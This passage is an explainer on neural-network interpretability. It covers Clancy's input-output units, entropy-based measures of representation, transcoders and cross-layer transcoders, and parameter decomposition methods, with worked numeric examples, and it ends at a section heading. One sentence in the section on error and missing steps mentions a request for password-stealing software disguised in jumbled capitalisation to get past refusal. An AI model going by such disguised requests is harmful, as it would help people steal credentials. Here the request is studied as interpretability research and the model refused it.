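Clancy imagines a neuron in an image network that responds to both cars and cat legs. Cars and cat legs don't appear at the same place in the same image, so they can share a neuron without much confusion. Later neurons can distinguish the two by the activity of other neurons. If the neurons for a cat's face, body and tail are also active, the shared neuron's activation indicates a leg.

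Clancy calls inputs *situationally connected* if they significantly influence the neuron at the same time, and *situationally separated* if they do so at different times. Most real inputs would fall in between. To measure this, he proposes counting how often an input significantly influences the neuron while the neuron is active, and comparing that with how often the neuron is active. He would then group the inputs that tend to occur together.

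An invented neuron, not one of Clancy's, makes the arithmetic concrete. It has four inputs, each of which is 1 if an earlier layer has detected a particular thing and 0 otherwise:

a = ReLU(0.8 × wheel + 0.8 × window + 0.8 × fur + 0.8 × paw − 1)

| Active inputs | Sum, including the bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Any one input | −0.2 | 0 |
| Wheel and window | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fur and paw | 0.6 | 0.6 |
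| Wheel and fur | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All four | 2.2 | 2.2 |

If cars and cat legs are equally common and never appear together, each input takes part in half of the neuron's activations. The wheel and window inputs always occur together, as do fur and paw. Clancy's method would therefore find two groups of inputs, and so two sub-neural inouts.

The weights alone don't determine these groups. All four are equal, so the neuron detects any two of its inputs, and only the images it receives pair the wheel with the window. Wheel with fur also gives 0.6, which is harmless if that pair never occurs, but a cat asleep under a parked car would activate the neuron without showing either a car window or a paw. A mapping's weights stay fixed after training, but the boundary between these two mappings changes with the data. Analysts who use mappings therefore still face the problem of choosing a dataset, which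 Bolukbasi and colleagues ran into with BERT.

The two parts also don't add up to the original neuron. Suppose we build one neuron for wheel and window and another for fur and paw, each with weights of 0.8 and a bias of −1, and add their activations. The pair matches the original for cars and for cat legs, but it gives 0 instead of 0.6 for wheel with fur, and 1.2 instead of 2.2 for all four inputs. Halving the bias doesn't help, because a wheel alone would then give 0.3 instead of 0. Clancy acknowledges that base inouts aren't fully separable, because they share an output and a bias with the rest of the neuron. DUNE avoids this problem by adding the subunits' sums before applying any nonlinearity.

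### Five routes to one meaning

Another invented example is a neuron in a simple robot, with a bias of −1 and five inputs of weight 1.5. The inputs stand for a bump, a ledge, heat, smoke and a loud noise. Any one of them alone gives the neuron an activation of 0.5, which makes the robot back away.

If the five dangers never coincide, grouping the inputs to the robot's neuron by when they occur gives five groups. Clancy would still count one representation, because the output means "back away" every time. The number of groups therefore need not equal the number of meanings, although the two match for the wheel-and-fur neuron, which has two groups and, on his account, two meanings.

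To tell such cases apart, Clancy requires the output of a *representational inout* to stand for "a defined set of variation that is differentiated from surrounding variation". That is, the output must distinguish one part of what can vary from the rest. The variation can be in the network's input, such as whether a car is present, or in its output, such as whether the robot backs away. The inout can also be much larger than a neuron. Clancy suggests that a large group of neurons might together represent the spatial relations on a chessboard.

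He also proposes a practical test based on the activity of later neurons. The analyst groups a neuron's inputs, checks that each group can activate the neuron, and records which later neurons are active with each group. If a later neuron is active with several groups, Clancy assumes that it doesn't distinguish them. If it is active with only one, the groups probably have different meanings.

PURE does not look ahead in this way. For CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, looking ahead would at least test whether the network later treats photographs and the printed word differently.

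Clancy adds some rules of thumb for doubtful cases. A group of several inputs that work together is more likely to have its own meaning than an input that activates the neuron by itself. He also doubts that a neuron often has more than two or three meanings. He expects separate groups to share one meaning more often in certain parts of the network, such as the early layers.

The cases already described only partly support the first of these rules. It gives the intended answer for lipstick and wild boar, which presumably each involve several lower-layer neurons. But a photograph of Spider-Man and his printed name are also complex patterns, and the rule would wrongly split them if the neuron represents the character. The rule errs in the other direction for the oven and freezer with the same beep, because each sets it off alone and yet the beep means two things. NeuronScope and DUNE sometimes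 found more meanings than the proposed limit of two or three. Their counts depend heavily on the method, so they don't refute Clancy, who says that the limit needs testing.

### Recognition, prescription and response

Clancy also sorts inouts by their role in the network. *Recognition* inouts represent something in the input, such as a curve or a dog. *Response* inouts represent something in the output, such as walking. *Prescription* inouts connect the two, as in a toy robot that runs away when it sees something large move.

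Clancy calls the transition from recognition to response the *signifier divide* and expects it to be sharp in some pathways and blurred in others. Whether a neuron is described by what activates it or by what it causes depends on which description is simpler. One could describe a neuron that makes an image generator draw a curve by listing 60,000 situations in which it is active, but "draws a curve here" is much shorter. Some networks have almost nothing on one side of the divide. An image classifier, for example, has hardly any response side because its output describes its input.

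Within these roles, Clancy distinguishes three idealised structures by how often a neuron is active compared with its inputs:

- In a *detection* structure, the inputs occur together, each has a small influence, and the neuron is active less often than they are. If wheels and windows each appear in 20 per cent of images but appear together in only 10 per cent, a neuron that needs both is active in 10 per cent.
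- In a *trigger* structure, the inputs occur separately and each has a large influence, so the neuron is active more often. If the robot meets each of its five dangers 4 per cent of the time, its neuron is active 20 per cent of the time.
- In a *fluid* structure, the neuron is active about as often as its inputs and passes on a continuous quantity. Many of them together might turn a ball's position into a position for the hand that catches it.

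Clancy thinks that neurons generally start out fluid and that training pushes some of them towards detection or trigger structures. He predicts more detection structures on the recognition side. He expects trigger structures to cluster in the early layers, where they discard irrelevant differences such as colour or lighting, and again at the divide, where many situations lead to one behaviour. Gerstner and Schütze found that neuron types vary with depth, but they classified neurons by the directions of their weights, so their results neither confirm nor contradict these predictions.

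### Problems with the definition

Almost any part of a network that takes inputs and produces an output is an inout, so we learn very little about something by calling it an inout. Clancy anticipates this objection and answers that he made the definition general on purpose, to avoid assuming that neurons or any other structure are fundamental. He identifies the inouts worth studying by their value, meaning how much they help the network reduce its loss. A valuable inout must lie on a path from the network's input to its output, help to recognise something in the input, and change the output in a useful way.

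Value narrows the candidates but doesn't determine their boundaries. Clancy concedes that training assigns a direction of improvement to every parameter, and hence to every possible group of parameters, without favouring any one grouping. He says people have to choose the boundaries themselves, as biologists do when they define a species by whether its members can reproduce together. That rule is useful even though horses and donkeys, which are separate species, can interbreed.

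The definition of a representational inout has a different weakness, because it uses the word "represents" to define a representation. The definition therefore depends entirely on the word "differentiated", and Clancy gives no way to measure differentiation.

Clancy also leaves "significant" influence undefined, which he acknowledges is a serious problem. His procedure counts an input as significant if the neuron that sends it has passed its own activation threshold. This ignores the connection's weight, so input from a very active neuron would count even if that weight were almost zero. He also treats everything that comes directly from the network's input as significant, so in the first layer every input would have the maximum frequency and the groups would disappear. PURE's contribution scores avoid both problems because they multiply each activation by its effect on the neuron.

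The threshold for the neuron's own output also matters. The wheel-and-fur neuron outputs 0.6 for two active inputs and 1.4 for three. An analyst using a threshold of 0.5 would find both of its meanings, but with a threshold of 1 the neuron would not count as active for an ordinary car or cat leg.

A deeper problem with the look-ahead test is that every later neuron receives the same 0.6, whether it came from a car or a cat leg. If a later neuron responds differently in the two cases, the difference must come from its other inputs. Suppose a "car" neuron adds this activation to the output of a road detector, which is 0 or 1, and has a bias of −1.2. It gives 0.4 for a car on a road and 0 for a cat on a carpet, so by this test the activation has two meanings. But it also gives 0.4 for a cat crossing a road. A few such images would make it seem that the network doesn't distinguish the two groups.

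The test can also find too many meanings. The robot might have another neuron that combines "back away" with a sensor on the robot's right side and makes the robot turn left. That neuron would be active after a bump on the right but not after smoke, although "back away" means the same thing both times. The motor neurons would respond alike to all five dangers, and the test has no rule for cases where some later neurons respond alike and others don't.

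Clancy also acknowledges that the next layer may treat two groups alike while a later layer separates them. He hopes this is rare, because checking every later layer would make the search far harder.

The idea of a sub-neural representation is also in tension with Clancy's own rule. The wheel-and-window part of the neuron has no output except the neuron's, which is the same for cars and cat legs, so by that rule it doesn't differentiate between them. A larger frame that includes the neurons for roads or tails does. The flexible frame is an advantage here, since the analyst can enlarge it until the output separates the two cases. But the unit with a clear meaning is then larger than a neuron, although the example was meant to introduce a smaller one.

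Clancy says that the necessary software doesn't yet exist and that validating his predictions is outside the scope of his paper. But parts of the procedure are already practical. PURE and DUNE cover much of his first step by measuring contributions and grouping them. He also suggests checking that step's results with sparse autoencoders, which avoid the search for parts of neurons. The procedure still lacks a way to measure whether an output differentiates one thing from another.

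### Four conditions from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they claim that activity in some part of the brain represents faces or numbers. Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), distinguish four kinds of evidence for such claims. They express three of them with *entropy*, which measures uncertainty:

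H(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of x, and p(x) is the probability of each. The result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. The *mutual information* between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x | y)

Here H(x | y) is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, once y is known. Let s be the feature of interest, n some other feature, and r the response of the unit under study. Then

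- sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
- specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)
- invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's variation that the feature explains. A unit is invariant to another feature if that feature explains none of the variation that s leaves unexplained. All three range from 0 to 1. (Medical tests use the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" for different quantities.)

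The fourth condition, *functionality*, is causal because it requires later processes to use the information in the response. The best evidence for it is an intervention. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion. The stimulation biased reports of the perceived motion towards that direction.

The first two measures can also depend on what else the analyst holds fixed. Suppose a brain area responds only to the colour of apples, and red apples in the experiment tend to be ripe while green ones don't. The response then predicts ripeness even though it tracks only colour. *Conditional* sensitivity, I(s; r | n) / H(s | n), is zero here, because among apples of one colour the response provides no information about ripeness.

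### One bit out of two

These measures can be applied to the example of the cars and cat legs. Suppose a network's input is always one of four equally likely situations: a car, an empty street, a cat leg or a dog leg. A neuron is active for the car and the cat leg and inactive for the other two. Observing only its activation reduces uncertainty about the situation from 2 bits to 1, because two situations remain possible either way. Knowing whether the scene is a street or an animal removes the last bit. An active neuron then indicates a car if the scene is a street, or a cat leg if it is an animal.

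The neuron's scores depend on the feature the analyst chooses.

| Feature | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the four situations it is | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Whether there is a car | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Whether there is a car, given the type of scene | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Whether there is a car or a cat leg | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The neuron detects cars poorly on its own, but perfectly once the type of scene is known. Even then, its specificity is only 0.5, because half of its variation occurs in animal scenes, where its activity is unrelated to cars. Its invariance to cat legs is 0, because when there is no car, the presence of a cat leg fully determines whether the neuron is active.

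In the last row, "car or cat leg" gets perfect scores, just as "lipstick or wild boar" would for a neuron that responded to exactly those two things. An analyst who allows any list as a feature can make every neuron look as if it has one meaning. The measures can't rule out such lists, so the analyst needs another test, such as the prediction test from the first section.

In a simplified case, the robot faces four equally likely situations (a bump, a ledge, an open floor and a closed door), and its neuron is active for the first two. The neuron scores 0.5 for sensitivity to the situation and 1 for specificity, exactly the same as the neuron for cars and cat legs. Information about the input therefore also can't show that one neuron has two meanings and the other has one, so the difference has to come from functionality.

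An intervention could reveal whether a neuron's meaning depends on context. If researchers raise the first neuron's activation, the network should become more likely to report a car in a street scene and a cat in an animal scene. Raising the robot's neuron should make it back away in every scene. This improves on looking ahead because the researchers change only the neuron, not the rest of the context. They would still have to distinguish an effect that changes from one that disappears. Bau's door units had no effect in the sky, but that doesn't suggest they meant something else there.

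### Applying the measures to a real network

Artificial networks are in some ways easier to test than brains. Noise, arousal and mood change a brain area's response and so lower its specificity. A network with fixed weights and no random steps has no such noise, so any shortfall in specificity must come from some other feature of the input. Researchers can also change any activation or weight. Pohl and colleagues suggest that their framework is a natural starting point for comparing methods across neuroscience and AI, though they designed it to organise evidence, not to settle what a representation is.

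The scores still depend on how often each situation occurs. If street scenes make up 90 per cent of the total instead of half, and half of those still contain cars, the neuron's sensitivity to cars rises from 0.38 to 0.76, even though the neuron itself has not changed. An analyst who used only traffic photographs would conclude that it is only a car detector.

When activations are continuous, researchers must again decide what counts as significant. The formulas use a probability for each value of r, and researchers often estimate these probabilities by sorting activations into a few bins, which can bias the results. Clancy's threshold is the simplest version, with two bins. More bins keep more detail but need more data. Researchers can instead estimate sensitivity with a probe. A probe that misses part of the relationship underestimates sensitivity, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the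 information is absent.

The same theory limits one of Clancy's claims about the signifier divide. He expects representations to gain information about the network's input until they reach the divide, and to lose it afterwards. But by a theorem called the data processing inequality, information about a source can't increase along a causal chain. A whole layer therefore can't contain more information about the input than the layer it was computed from. A single neuron can contain more than any one of the neurons that feed into it, because it combines several. Information could therefore peak at the divide in individual neurons, and researchers would have to look for the peak there.

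Neuroscience also offers some support for a frame of adjustable size. Individual neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge's orientation, but their activity also depends on contrast. According to Pohl and colleagues, researchers can read the orientation from the whole population regardless of contrast. Whether this brain area passes the test of invariance therefore depends on whether the unit is a single neuron or the whole population.

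Sub-neural inouts can be tested more directly by ablating part of a neuron. Setting the wheel and window weights to zero in the first invented neuron removes its response to cars and leaves its response to cat legs at 0.6. Changing the neuron's activation as a whole could not do this. The result is a good reason to treat the two parts as separate units for an intervention, and it fits the finer control that Bağcı and colleagues got from DUNE's subunits. But it doesn't show that the parts have separate meanings. Removing the robot's weight for heat would stop it from backing away from heat without changing its response to the other four dangers, yet on Clancy's account its neuron has only one meaning.

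## Transcoders, which replace a layer's mapping with simpler parts

Clancy's inouts are parts of the original network. Researchers can also train a more readable imitation of one of the network's mappings and analyse the parts of that imitation instead. A *transcoder* is an imitation of this kind for an MLP layer. It has many more units than the residual stream has dimensions, but only a few of them are active on any one token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) developed the idea, which others had already suggested, and presented a way to trace connections between the units.

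### A different training target

For an MLP input x, their transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row of W_enc, its *encoder vector*, determines which inputs activate it. Its column of W_dec, its *decoder vector*, is what it adds to the output. A transcoder feature is therefore a small input-output mapping that reads one direction and writes another, just as a neuron does. Training minimises

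‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the imitation. The second penalises the total activation, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

An SAE can use the same architecture and penalty as a transcoder, with only the training target changed. An SAE learns to reproduce the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. An SAE's features can describe what an activation contains, but its training doesn't account for how the layer computes its output from its input.

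### Separating the connection from the input

Suppose feature A has the decoder vector (2, 1, 0), and feature B in a later layer has the encoder vector (0.5, −0.2, 1). The residual stream carries what A writes to the layer where B reads it. A's direct contribution to the sum inside B's ReLU is A's activation times the dot product of the two vectors:

z_A × (2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) + 0 × 1) = 0.8 z_A.

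A contributes 0.8 times its activation to B's sum, so it contributes 2.4 when its activation is 3 and 0.4 when its activation is 0.5. The activation depends on the input, but the factor 0.8 comes from the weights alone and is the same for every input. This calculation leaves out the rescaling step before each layer and covers only the direct path. A can also affect B through attention or through features in between. B can be inactive even when A is active. For example, if A contributes 2.4 and everything else contributes −3, B's sum is −0.6 and its activation is 0.

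SAEs on either side of an MLP layer don't allow this separation. For example, a layer might have a single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with one SAE feature before it that measures x₁ and another that measures x₂. A third feature, after the layer, receives the neuron's output with a weight of 1. When x₂ is 1, raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the third feature by 0.1. When x₂ is 0, the same change has no effect because the neuron stays off. The strength of the connection is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and an average would describe neither. A real layer has thousands of neurons that can switch on or off in this way.

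A transcoder could imitate this layer with one feature that has the encoder vector (1, 1) and a bias of −1. The nonlinearity is now inside the feature, between its input and its output, and the connections from one feature to the next contain no MLP nonlinearity.

Dunefsky and colleagues explain why this matters with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this feature helps to activate a later one, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames always do. Researchers can at least partly answer these questions from the fixed part of the connection, without testing more sentences.

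### A feature identified without its examples

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on three language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced the original MLP output with the output of each and measured how much the model's next-token predictions worsened. For a given number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better. The comparison may slightly favour transcoders, because the researchers had limited computing power and tuned the learning rate only on them.

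They also looked at the top activating examples for 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of these, 16 SAE features but only 6 transcoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

In a more demanding test, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. For one of these "blind" case studies, they chose feature 355 from a transcoder for the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. They could use the weights and see activations on numbered tokens, but not the tokens themselves. To interpret features in the first layer, they compared each encoder vector with the model's vector for every token in its vocabulary to find which tokens would activate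 the feature directly.

They then traced what had activated feature 355 on one token, without looking at the text. The strongest contributions from the token itself came from features for semicolons, while earlier tokens contributed through features for years such as 1973, for surnames and for an opening bracket. The researchers concluded that feature 355 responds to semicolons between citations in brackets. They read the text afterwards and found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

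The connections had predicted the feature's inputs, which is better evidence than a description written to fit examples already seen. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that a few case studies can't show how often this works.

They also studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number greater than 37. They kept only a few units of one important layer and set the rest to zero. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while doing as well with neurons took many more units. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which promoted all the two-digit numbers about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

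### Features that write to several layers

Models often repeat a computation across layers, which makes these connections tedious to follow. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a separate transcoder for each layer to study the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". They found a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen, each of which activated the next.

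Their *cross-layer transcoder* shortens such paths by letting a feature write to its own layer and to every later one. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the feature activations in each layer, the imitation of the MLP output in layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

The training loss is the sum of the squared errors for all the layers plus a penalty on active features. In the Copenhagen example, features in the first layer took over the whole chain.

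Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The table describes the largest transcoder for each model.

| Model | Features | Active features per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When the features replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model at once, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50 per cent of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, as the researchers used only those where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent. Still, a replacement that predicts a different token half the time isn't a safe basis for explaining a particular answer.

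Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They add each layer's reconstruction error back in and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but this isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because adding the errors back would produce a match even with a very poor transcoder.

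An *attribution graph*, built from the local replacement model, shows how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the output. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for outputting that word's first letter, which in turn promote a feature for outputting "DAG".

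### Error and missing steps

The reconstruction errors appear in the graph as separate nodes that influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't explain what causes them. In one example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in jumbled capital and small letters, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training, so it may do worst on the unusual inputs that interest safety researchers most.

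Holding attention patterns fixed hides other steps. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer to the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, which can be crucial. In related work on Haiku, the researchers found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model gave an answer, an analyst might need to know why a "can't answer" feature was inactive.

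### Dictionaries of different sizes find different features

Adding features to a transcoder reduces its error but also changes what the features mean. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace a broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found that features became less general as the transcoder grew. In *feature absorption*, a broad feature stops responding to some of its cases because a narrower feature covers them. For example, a feature for American cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features.

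The best-known evidence on dictionary size concerns SAEs. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They tested completeness by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some, such as a feature for "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE and generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Others made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced existing features, because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had.

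To test whether features can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder vectors of a large one. The new SAE was trained to rebuild 49,152 vectors from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four dictionary entries for each. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o mini was given only the descriptions of the parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

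The sparsity penalty helps explain why large dictionaries contain such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, one for "blue" and one for "square". A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, can describe it with one. The penalty is lower for the larger dictionary, even though that dictionary adds no information.

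These results are good evidence that dictionary size partly determines the units, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is only a combination. The smaller dictionary accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so what distinguishes Einstein from him may lie in the other 45 per cent.

Leask and colleagues didn't test transcoders, but the same incentive applies to them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that splitting and absorption did not appear by default in its single-layer transcoders, so the problem may vary with the method.

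This objection has some practical replies. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, which is laborious and probably loses some detail. Olah argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) that units at the wrong level of detail mainly make a correct explanation harder to understand. He is more worried that a transcoder could produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the original layer's, because then the explanation would be false.

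### How a transcoder can be right for the wrong reason

Olah's example is a network that takes the absolute value of each input separately. It needs only two ReLU neurons per input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and transcoders normally find this solution. He then repeated one training example many times, with its first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder developed a feature for that example, although the network processed it in the same way as any other.

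A simplified version shows why. The feature

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

is 1 on the repeated example and can write 1 to all three outputs. One active feature then does the work of three, which the sparsity penalty rewards. But if x₁ rises to 1.1, the original network changes only the first output, whereas the new feature raises all three to 1.1. The two mappings agree on the example and disagree about what happens near it.

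A layer's *Jacobian* records exactly this. It is the table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. For the first three inputs and outputs of this example, the Jacobians are

| | Original network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

When Olah added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians, the memorised feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary. He also doubts that a transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian perfectly, because superposition probably adds small effects that aren't worth copying.

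Cross-layer transcoders can also miss steps in a network's calculation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a hand-built network with two layers. The first layer works out whether exactly one of a and b is true, and whether exactly one of c and d is true. The second layer checks whether both answers are yes. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder turned this two-step calculation into a lookup table, reproducing everything from features in the first layer and using none in the second.

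The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use favours such shortcuts because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors when they are concatenated into one vector. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, while four features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The Copenhagen example may contain such a shortcut. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another across layers, but the shorter cross-layer graph doesn't. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is less accurate.

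### Evidence from real models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), the most detailed recent test, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some of their features were close copies of single MLP neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that both closely matched the neuron's. These *neuron features* typically accounted for around half of all feature activity in late layers but were much rarer in early layers.

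In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the original layer's. The neuron features alone gave the same 0.3, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. Most features also depended on the random initialisation. In a pair of transcoders with 32,000 features each, about 9,800 features in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match.

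These results suggest that much of what a transcoder adds to the original neurons is not a stable part of the layer's mechanism, though the added features may still be useful. A transcoder had features that responded to particular two-word phrases in 76 per cent of the cases tested, while almost no neurons did. Such a feature may describe the input correctly even if the layer has no separate mechanism for the phrase. The study also tested only very small changes to the input, so it doesn't show how well the features predict the effects of larger interventions.

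Transcoders did better on a network whose true features are known. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the directions a transcoder wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, against 0.47 for an SAE. Learning the mapping therefore recovered more of the real structure than learning the activations did. But a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the typical feature was still far from exact.

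Checking the activations after each layer, as well as the final output, also limits how far a replacement's method can differ from the original model's. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to capture how a reasoning model differs from its base model. The base model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39 per cent of tokens, and the adapters reduced this to between 9 and 14 per cent. They also matched the reasoning model's hidden states better than the alternatives tested. But as Olah's example shows, a replacement can match the activations after every layer and still use a different method within a layer.

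Interventions on the original model provide a more independent check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching outputs can't distinguish between two mechanisms that behave alike in every test. But researchers can change the original model's activations along a transcoder feature's direction and see whether its output changes as the transcoder predicts. A transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur.

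Ameisen and colleagues compared the original model with the local replacement model by changing activations in the same way in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was already about 40 per cent, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The graphs are therefore useful for deciding which connections to test, and are most reliable over short distances. In their case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and checked only the direction of the effect, so even a successful test rarely confirmed the role of a single feature.

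## Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

A transcoder is a new network, so it can reach the right output by the wrong method. *Parameter decomposition* instead divides the original weights into units that each do one job and that the network needs only on some inputs. *Paper Summary*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. When a prompt doesn't call for this fact, removing the unit that stores it should leave the model's output unchanged.

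Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for the pieces:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible.
- Removing the pieces that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.

The third requirement matters because the whole network, taken as a single piece, would meet the other three.

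In the newer methods, each piece is a *rank-one* matrix, which takes the dot product of its input with one vector, v, and multiplies another vector, u, by the result. It resembles a transcoder feature without the nonlinearity. A neuron's incoming weights form such a piece, with u pointing along the neuron's axis. Other pieces may cover part of a neuron's weights or spread across many neurons, so the boundaries between pieces can be placed about as freely as those between Clancy's inouts.

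### Five features in two neurons

A toy network shows how this differs from splitting by neuron. It stores five features in two linear neurons, using weight vectors of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart.

| Feature | Weight into neuron 1 | Weight into neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the neurons' activations with that feature's vector, subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU. If only feature 2 is present, with a value of 1, the activations are (0.31, 0.95). The five dot products are 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, so the network outputs 0.69 for feature 2 and 0 for the rest.

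Splitting these weights by neuron gives two pieces, one for each column of weights. Feature 1 needs only the first piece, but the other four features need both. If we remove the first piece while feature 2 is present, the activations become (0, 0.95). The network then outputs 0.60 for feature 2 and 0.25 for feature 3, which isn't present.

Splitting by feature gives five pieces, one for each row. When only feature 2 is present, the other four pieces multiply inputs of 0, so we can remove any combination of them without changing the output. If the features are equally common and occur one at a time, an input needs 1.8 pieces on average under the first split and one under the second. The second split has more pieces than there are neurons, which is why these methods allow a matrix to have more pieces than rows or columns.

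### From attributions to random ablations

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), in January 2025. Each of its pieces had as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much every piece contributed to the output, kept the k highest-scoring pieces, and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. Another penalty pushed the pieces towards low rank.

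APD was impractical for anything but toy networks. Splitting a network with 28 million weights into ten thousand pieces would require storing 280 billion numbers. Researchers also had to choose k in advance, and the method recovered the known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. It used gradients to estimate which pieces the network needed, and these estimates could be wrong.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed these problems. Its method, SPD, uses rank-one pieces that each belong to a single weight matrix. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million weights, but storing a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers.

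SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with ablation. Each piece has a *causal importance* g for each input, from 0 (removable by any amount) to 1 (not removable at all). Testing every combination of ablations would take too long, so a small trained network for each piece predicts g from how strongly the input activates that piece. SPD then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 may keep any fraction of it. With g = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the piece keeps 80 per cent.

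Training adjusts the pieces and the importance predictions so that the randomly ablated network still gives the original output. Predicting g = 1 for every piece would achieve this trivially, so SPD also penalises the sum of gᵖ over all pieces, with p > 0. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy network it was tested on, including two on which APD failed.

### Ablations chosen to do damage

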